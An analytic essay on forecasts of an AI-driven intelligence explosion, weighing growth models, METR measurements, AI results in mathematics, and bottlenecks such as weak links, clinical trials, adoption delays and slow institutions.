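Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, bases his forecast on how the brain works. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he believes they all learn in much the same way. With that same design, people invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered and that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, lack.

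Once researchers find it, Byrnes expects them to need at most 30 person-years of further work to get from the first impressive results to AI far beyond human ability. That would take no more than two years and might happen within a single training run. Language models get near human level by imitating human text, but the system Byrnes describes would have to learn from scratch. He argues that a system able to reach human level that way could soon surpass it.

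Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the best answer in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that developers will have a weaker version of the method before the full one, and will run it on huge computers and combine it with language models. Language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took years to develop. Greenblatt expects the new method to need perhaps 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain at first and to become efficient only gradually. He forecasts a takeoff of roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

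Another commenter added that natural selection can keep only changes that help at the time, so the brain must have evolved through many steps that were each useful. Byrnes replied that the early steps might only do things that language models can already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was almost finished. A third commenter compared this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder ones that all worked, but the copy may not run until the last piece is in place.

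Byrnes's reply is consistent, but it depends on language models remaining research aids, like search engines, as he expected. If they can do more research by themselves, a new method will have to be a bigger advance to look like a jump, and they will be more likely to help find it.

### The burden of knowledge

Accumulated knowledge also slows people down, because they have to learn it before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 article. Using American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century, he found that inventors' age at their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years a decade. Inventors were also becoming more specialised, and their teams were growing by about 17 per cent a decade.

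In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones studied Nobel prize winners and other great inventors. Those working at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those working at its start, and they did not make up for the delay by producing more when they were older. For someone who retires at 65, starting at 31 instead of 23 shortens a career by about a fifth.

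Other causes may have contributed. Universities may demand longer training than the work needs, and cheap communication makes large teams easier to run. But knowledge has grown faster than human lifespans, so some burden of this kind is hard to avoid. This burden also limits how far faster learning can speed up change, since each generation of researchers has to relearn much of what the last one learned.

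Copying a trained AI system removes the need to teach each researcher separately. If a field takes 25 years to learn, a thousand human researchers need 25,000 years of education between them, whereas developers can train one system and run a thousand copies. Copying also avoids the loss of expertise when people retire or die. A single system can learn several fields, which should reduce the need for large teams of specialists who only partly understand one another.

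The original system must still be trained, then taught whatever people discover afterwards. Copying cannot supply knowledge that nobody has recorded, such as the feel of a delicate experiment, and it does not by itself make the next discovery easier. Identical copies may also share the same blind spots. In Henrich's equation, perfect copying reduces *α* to zero, so no skill is lost. But if every copy tries the same things, *β* also falls to zero, and the average level of skill never rises.

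## Could AI compress a century of progress into a decade?

If copies of an AI system can do researchers' work, the supply of research depends on computers rather than on how quickly people grow up and study. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue from this that advanced AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

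In one thought experiment, the events of 1925 to 2025 all happen in the decade after 1925. The first non-stop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

### The argument from research effort

The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a figure of 4 per cent, which would double it about every 18 years.

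The supply of AI labour grows much faster because two trends multiply. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each year developers need only about a tenth as much computing to get equally good answers. They note that in late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) from its GPT-3.5 model, and that less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing available for running AI systems also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of copies of a given system that companies can run grow 25-fold a year, doubling every eleven weeks.

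MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human research. They get that figure by comparing annual growth rates of 2,400 per cent and 4 per cent. Doubling times are a better guide over several years, and by that measure AI labour grows about 80 times as fast.

This growth makes little difference while AI can do only a small part of a researcher's job. That changes at what they call parity, when AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. Total research effort then grows as fast as AI research effort. Suppose developers begin with 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts, and there are roughly ten million human researchers. If the number of AI researchers grows 25-fold a year, it matches the number of human researchers in about 17 months.

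They expect parity within two decades, and perhaps within one. Their evidence is mostly scores on tests of science and programming, and they concede that these tests consist of well-defined tasks with quick feedback. Real researchers have to choose what to work on and may wait days for a result. This gap is serious because the rest of the argument depends on parity.

In their conservative case, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and parity arrives only after power shortages have stopped developers from training larger models. Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade after parity. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade needs only a 600-fold rise, and that their conservative case would deliver more than 300 years' worth. After allowing for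 experiments and equipment that can't be sped up, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the projected growth still exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

### The same inputs in 2026

Newer estimates of efficiency gains are lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. That estimate excludes hardware improvements. MacAskill and Moorhouse relied on prices, which also fall when chips get cheaper, so multiplying the fall in prices by the growth in computing counts some hardware gains twice. With 3.2 in place of 10, the AI workforce grows about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold, which is still faster than in the conservative case.

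AI's abilities, on the other hand, have improved faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. The nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2025 the horizon was doubling about every seven months, and MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that models might automate many month-long tasks within three to six years. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the trend continues, they will reach a working month of about 167 hours in less than ten months.

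### What a tenfold compression requires

To turn research effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from the economics of growth. Without its constant, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*φ* × *R*^*λ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves, and *R* is research effort. *φ* describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones and negative if earlier researchers have used up the easy ideas. If *φ* is below 1, steady percentage growth in technology requires ever more research effort.

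*λ* measures how well researchers work in parallel. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

Now suppose technology is to follow the path it would have taken anyway, but ten times faster. At every level of *A*, d*A*/d*t* must be ten times what it would have been. The term *A*^*φ* is the same on both paths, because technology is at the same level, so the whole increase has to come from *R*^*λ*:

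research effort needed = 10^(1/*λ*) × effort at the same stage of the slow path

Making progress ten times as fast takes ten times the effort if *λ* is 1 and a hundred times if *λ* is 0.5. Each year on the fast path covers a decade of the slow one, so effort must also grow as much in one year as it would have in ten. If it grows 4 per cent a year on the slow path, it must grow 48 per cent a year on the fast one (1.04^10 = 1.48).

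Research effort cannot suddenly jump tenfold, so a more realistic calculation starts from today's level and raises effort by a constant percentage each year. Solving the equation this way gives these results, with 4 per cent growth on the slow path.

| *λ* | Extra effort at each stage of the fast path | Rise over ten years needed for a century of progress, starting from today's effort | Progress in ten years if effort grows fivefold a year |
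|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | about 850-fold | 316 years' worth |
| 0.75 | 22 times | about 2,600-fold | 284 years' worth |
| 0.5 | 100 times | about 25,000-fold | 222 years' worth |

The results for a *λ* of 1 are close to those of MacAskill and Moorhouse. At 0.5, a century of progress takes more effort than even their cautious figure of 10,000-fold, but fivefold annual growth still supplies far more than enough. That growth would fall short of a century of progress only if *λ* were below about 0.27, the value at which doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only about a fifth.

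So if the equation is right, the conclusion holds even with large errors in the inputs. The equation itself is less certain, because nobody has multiplied research effort by ten million, and a value of *λ* that describes a slowly growing human workforce may not apply to a vast number of near-identical machines with the same blind spots. *R* also measures only thinking, while research needs experiments and equipment too, and people have to adopt what it produces.

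### When AI improves AI

The conservative case does not require an intelligence explosion, the rapid rise in AI capability that could follow if AI did the research that improves AI. An explosion would make it much easier to compress a century of progress into a decade, and the same equation shows when one could occur.

Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose the number of computers is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in step with *A*. The equation becomes

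d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(*φ* + *λ*)

and growth speeds up if *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1. This is Kremer's old feedback between people and ideas, with software in place of children.

Researchers usually express the condition as a return, *r* = *λ* / (1 − *φ*), the number of times efficiency doubles when total research input to date doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research input more than doubles efficiency, so the next doubling comes sooner, while if *r* is below 1, progress fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the second case with AI researchers that double the performance of the next generation, which then achieves only a 1.5-fold improvement.

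Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and two co-authors produced the best-known estimates in 2025. Tadepalli reports that Daniel Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4 by comparing how fast software had improved in several fields with the growth in research input. Davidson and Thomas Houlden chose a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows how wide that range is, assuming that *λ* is 1 and the first doubling takes three months.

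| Return *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 4,500 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 8 months |

MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that such a loop would accelerate. Given this range, it is hard to justify much more confidence either way.

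### How long each round takes

Taken literally, any return above 1 means *A* reaches infinity on a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this comes partly from treating the feedback as continuous. In reality, an AI system has to design and train its successor before the successor can do any research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord calls the length of each round the generation time.

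If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. That would require the rounds to shorten towards zero quickly enough, for example by halving each time.

Ord doubts that generation times can keep shrinking like this. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months to develop, and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. He thinks it quite plausible that growth would accelerate as machines replaced people in the loop, settle at a fast exponential rate once generation times could get no shorter, and then level off.

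This matters more for predictions of a literal singularity than for predictions of a century's progress in a decade. If the shortest possible round took a month and each round doubled *A*, *A* would still grow 4,096-fold in a year. Ord warns that AI could be dangerous even if it only moved AI research along its ordinary path at ten times the speed.

Ord also shows that measuring returns over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns may be quite different at higher levels of *A*. This applies to all the estimates of *r* above. He treats a measured return above 1 as weak evidence for an explosion.

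### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, objects to a different assumption, implied by a single return, that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

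Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI work is spread over more tasks.

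He combines several estimates of efficiency growth and gets 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, or about 2.5-fold. Staff numbers at leading AI companies, which he uses to measure research input, grew by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of the two, 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in its tests. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. After removing the growth that came from more computing power, he gets a return of 3.45.

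He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs from the ranges in published studies. In 49 per cent of them, both returns were above 1. He warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

METR's latest figures therefore change his result less than one might expect. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about a sixth shorter than the 131 days he used. The shorter time raises the return on capability but leaves the return on efficiency unchanged.

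The efficiency estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. One team retrained older AI designs with and without individual innovations. The innovations they studied made AI about 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of 2.6 of that gain came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of computing. If that is right, efficiency improves by only about 9% a year when computing is fixed, the return falls to about 0.1, and an explosion driven by software alone would end almost immediately.

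Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely than his figures suggest. But it omits the possibility that AI becomes far better than any person at choosing research directions, which could make one more likely.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some direct evidence from inside an AI company, the developer of the Claude models. According to a summary by the blogger Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

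Outsiders cannot check how METR reached these conclusions. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings led him to expect AI to take over AI research much sooner than he previously thought, but made him only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments. He thinks this rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still appear later.

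A doubling is also much less than a tenfold speed-up. In the ideas equation, with *λ* between 1 and 0.5, doubling the pace of progress takes two to four times the research effort, while a tenfold speed-up takes ten to a hundred times. And METR measured the pace of AI development at one company, whereas fitting a century of progress into a decade would require faster progress in technology as a whole.

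METR's time horizons have a similar limitation. Ord compares them to the average time a machine runs before it fails. An infinite horizon would mean only that a model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests.

METR has begun to test models on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

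In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, the three measures that show acceleration mostly concern programming and mathematics. In both subjects a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

### Mathematics

By one count, progress in mathematics has already sped up by much more than tenfold. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked when mathematicians or AI systems had resolved them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The recent rate is therefore at least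 68 times the earlier average.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so the 32 problems were not mainly ones that a computer could settle by searching for a counterexample. But the ranking measures how much attention a problem gets, not how difficult or useful it is. AI companies have good reason to aim at famous problems, so the count may exaggerate how much the rest of mathematics has sped up.

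AI's successes have also spread quickly across mathematics. As late as August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that the greatest of them had come on problems posed by one mathematician, Paul Erdős. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of the subject. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of these were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

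Mathematics suits AI unusually well. Mathematicians had spent generations deciding which questions were worth asking and stating them precisely, so AI started with a large stock of well-posed problems. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so even if nine attempts in ten fail, the failures waste little more than electricity and nobody has to read them. A proof also needs no laboratory, patients or factory. A biologist looking for a new drug has none of these advantages, and an engineer has only some of them.

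MacAskill and Moorhouse expected this unevenness. They argue that if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced far enough, average progress could still reach a century's worth in a decade, even with medicine and particle physics at a standstill. They may be right about the average, but the result would not necessarily be a step change. A decade that produced only theorems would leave most of daily life unchanged, because theorems were only part of what transformed people's lives in the twentieth century, along with antibiotics, electricity grids and fertiliser.

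The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects some to appear once mathematicians have understood the new ideas, because mathematics has usually helped the rest of science that way. If people have to work through the ideas themselves, the benefits will arrive at a human pace. He notes that society could also hand that work to AI, though he would rather it did not.

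The present pace may not last even within mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao (Tao, 2026) warns that AI is using up good open problems faster than people can replace them. Anyone can invent endless new questions, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi, but few would teach mathematicians anything. At the rate of the past six months, the problems still open on djbinder's list would run out within about a year. Replacing them with equally useful ones requires judgement about what is worth asking, and METR's tests suggest that AI is still much weaker at that kind of work.

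## What could keep a rapid advance from becoming a rapid transformation?

Making research ten times as fast takes more than extra thinking. Someone has to grow cells, build prototypes and wait for results, and then other people have to put the results to use. Any of these steps could hold up the rest, however capable AI becomes.

Take a research project that lasts ten months. Nine months go on reading, analysis and writing, which AI can do, and one goes on laboratory work, which it can't. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 months. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes one month. Making 90 per cent of the work infinitely fast therefore makes the whole ten times faster and no more. When AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *k*,

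speed-up of the whole = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. It implies that a century of progress can fit into a decade only if AI eliminates at least 90 per cent of the time taken by research steps that have to follow one another.

Companies can also run thousands of projects at once, but this helps only where one project doesn't need another's results. In *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI criticises the standard growth models for ignoring this limit. The models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Even after dropping that assumption, Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

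### Weak links

Economists call a step that holds back all the others a weak link. Their usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although nearly everything else on board worked. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

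How much a weak link matters depends on whether people can work around it. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. If *σ* is below 1, every kind of work is essential, and an unlimited supply of one kind adds only a limited amount to output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a relative of the formula with which Hanson combined his growth modes. If work that makes up a share *s* of the economy's costs becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes,

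output is multiplied by [1 / (1 − *s*)]^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All office and other thinking work (a third) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| 90% of the economy | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a *σ* of 0.3. Part of their evidence is that computers have become much more powerful since 2000, yet the share of American business income that pays for them has fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other things, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it.

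The gains in the table are small partly because the formula doesn't account for workers changing jobs. In Jones and Tonetti's example, thinking work earns half of all pay, and AI supplies an unlimited amount of it. If all the people AI replaced moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the workforce in those jobs would double and output would rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19, which is still a modest gain.

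### A slow explosion

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over work in the past. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By this count, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in the American private economy in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". They infer from it that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure falls to 0.1.

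They then simulated an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate they have across the private economy. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in the whole private economy | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over workers | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
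| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Income becomes infinite | not this century | shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Jones and Tonetti describe even the fast version as a notably slow explosion. It is still extremely quick compared with earlier transitions, because the economy goes from ordinary growth to something unrecognisable in about 40 years, or one and a half generations. Weak links delay the change in this simulation but do not prevent it.

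AI may do harm sooner than it creates wealth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that an economy has to strengthen nearly all its weak links to grow much faster, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. An AI system that was superb at programming and nothing else would add little to output, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

### If machines take over the remaining tasks

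Most critics of the forecast accept the arithmetic but dispute how long people will remain the weak link. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds nothing in the model specific to AI. New ideas in the model improve machines at every task at once, whereas a company would have good reason to aim its research at whatever was holding it back. The model also leaves out AI that improves AI and digital workers whose numbers grow with investment.

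Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. After that, the weak links would be things like energy, and growth would reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The prediction relies heavily on METR's time horizons, which mostly measure software tasks, and on the claim that the same trend extends to physical tasks.

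Even if the robots work, the time needed to manufacture them could slow the transformation. The world's car makers build about 90 million vehicles a year. At that rate, building enough robots to do the work of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take almost 40 years if each robot replaced one worker, or 13 if each worked three shifts. It would take much less time if robots could build robot factories. Trammell and Korinek, who review the economics of full automation, find that machines able to reproduce themselves would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, while automated research alone might not.

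In theory the weak links could disappear. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Every bottleneck task is automated, though people may keep some work that growth does not depend on, and the economy then grows as fast as its computing power. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that much less automation can produce explosive growth. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce it within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

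That proviso is the main point in dispute, and checking AI's work may be unusually hard to hand over. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies it as the last weak link, because even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, people still have to make sure it did what they wanted. They could let AI check AI, but then they would have to trust the checker. Formal proofs spare mathematicians this problem, but medicine and law have nothing like them.

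### Delays that thinking may not shorten

Some work takes time because of physics or biology. Cells need time to divide, and a study of ageing in mice lasts as long as the mice live. More intelligence can still reduce the number of experiments researchers need. Finding the shape of a single protein in a laboratory used to take months or years, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict many protein shapes in minutes or hours. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Where such data don't exist, researchers must do the experiments first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that particle physics will speed up less than most fields, because each new question may need a new machine.

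Clinical trials are the clearest example of a delay that greater intelligence would do little to shorten. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. A more intelligent designer could have saved at most those two days. Most of the remaining time went on manufacturing doses, giving them to volunteers and waiting for enough people in the trial to catch the disease.

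Eleven months was still very fast, since the previous record for a new vaccine was about four years. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally complete one by one. Similar money and urgency could speed up other medicines too. Intelligence would help more with choosing what to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if half the candidates AI picked succeeded, the same number of trials would yield about five times as many medicines. A drug meant to delay dementia by ten years would still need a long trial, unless researchers found an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicted the result.

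Construction is easier to speed up than biology. A chip factory takes roughly twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan, and much of the difference comes from permits, experience and site organisation, all of which better planning could improve. Robots could also work through the night. Some delays would remain, because concrete takes weeks to reach its full strength and the factory's most complex machines have long waiting lists.

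Energy projects face all these delays. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially. Engineering studies take up part of that time, and AI could do them in days. But it couldn't so easily produce the transformers or persuade a landowner to accept a power line.

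### Four decades of electric motors

New machines often raise productivity only after people reorganise their work around them. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). American power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s. By 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, and their share took another two decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations opened.

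A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft down to the machines, and a broken belt could stop a whole room. Builders stacked the workshops on several floors to keep every machine close to the engine. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

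The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then spread out on one floor, with the machines in the order the work required, and a worker could stop one without stopping the others. But this required a new building, and most owners already had a profitable one. They also needed architects and engineers who knew how to design for electricity, and cheap power from large regional utilities, which came only in the 1910s. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

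More intelligence would have shortened only part of this delay. A brilliant engineer could have designed the ideal electric factory in 1890, but the owner of a sound steam-powered mill would still have had good reason to keep running the mill. That decision depends on how large the gain from switching is. Few owners would demolish a working factory to save a fifth of their costs, but they would have little choice if a rival produced ten times as much with the same workers. If AI brings gains of that size, the wait could be far shorter than it was for electricity.

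### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that AI will follow the path of electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI's economic and social effects to unfold over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean that the effects will be small.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption by people and organisations. Each stage has its own limits on speed. A model may pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job consists largely of things the exam doesn't test. Developers learn about those things only by trying products on real work, which they have to do slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used tool meant to warn American hospitals of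 sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it at one hospital system, it missed two-thirds of the cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time a warning was of little use.

AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between ability and use. Sarma and colleagues report a large survey from 2023 in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is only approximate, because the survey's answers shift by 10 to 15 years with the wording of the question.

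Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that doctors, lawyers and programmers were already using chatbots widely, often before their employers had decided whether to allow it. Workers can start using a chatbot without any changes to their office. They also argued that AI companies could automate their own research without waiting for anyone else, so capabilities might advance rapidly while institutions such as hospitals were still deciding whether to adopt them.

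Steven Byrnes, who expects a sudden jump in AI, argues that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy almost at once, although nobody redesigns it for them. They ask questions, learn the local habits and find work that needs doing. An AI system as capable as a person could do the same, whereas somebody had to build a suitable factory for an electric motor.

So far each side is right about part of the economy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly write sensible code four years earlier and now produce most of the code that the leading AI companies use. That change took about a tenth as long as electrification. But programmers work on computers, can test the results at once and belong to firms eager to use their own products. The comparison with immigrants also holds only if AI can do a whole job reliably. Early evidence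 from jobs where errors can injure people supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

### What the productivity figures show

If AI had already transformed the economy, each hour of work would produce much more than before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had risen 2.1 percent over a year (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That growth rate was at the low end of its range for the past two years and close to its average since the late 1940s.

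Jason Furman, formerly Barack Obama's chief economic adviser, reached a similar conclusion in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). The United States is in one of the largest peacetime investment booms in its history, yet Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised its GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the money goes on imports. The rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

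These figures rule out a transformation of the whole American economy by late 2026, but not smaller gains. If a quarter of workers used AI to save 4 per cent of their hours and spent that time on other useful work, output per hour would rise by 1 per cent. Over two years, that would add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons. Jones and Tonetti cite forecasts for the next decade that range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 0.7 points, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Even the higher forecast would be hard to confirm from a year or two of data.

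The figures may also understate progress at first. A company that spends a year retraining staff and rewriting its procedures records the cost immediately and the benefit later, so its measured productivity can fall before it rises. Some advances, such as proofs of famous theorems, hardly affect GDP.

The figures are also of little help in predicting the 2030s. Electric motors had little measurable effect on American industry in 1899, though large effects came later. A technology that was going to disappoint would have looked the same at that stage. The figures will become more informative if AI takes over a whole industry and output there still fails to rise.

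### Institutions that keep their old pace

Discoveries do not speed up lawmaking, elections or public debate. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the mismatch between faster technology and unchanged human institutions asymmetric acceleration. If technology moves ten times faster and people do not, the effect is the same as if technology had kept its pace and people had become ten times slower. In the terms of their thought experiment, it is as if all the twentieth century's inventions had arrived on schedule but everyone had been awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

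At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his reply to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier. A four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of technological change, so voters would judge a government on events as far apart as the first transistor radios and the World Wide Web.

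Slow institutions delay technologies that need official permission, such as medicines and power lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice. But products that need no permission can spread before anyone has agreed on rules for them.

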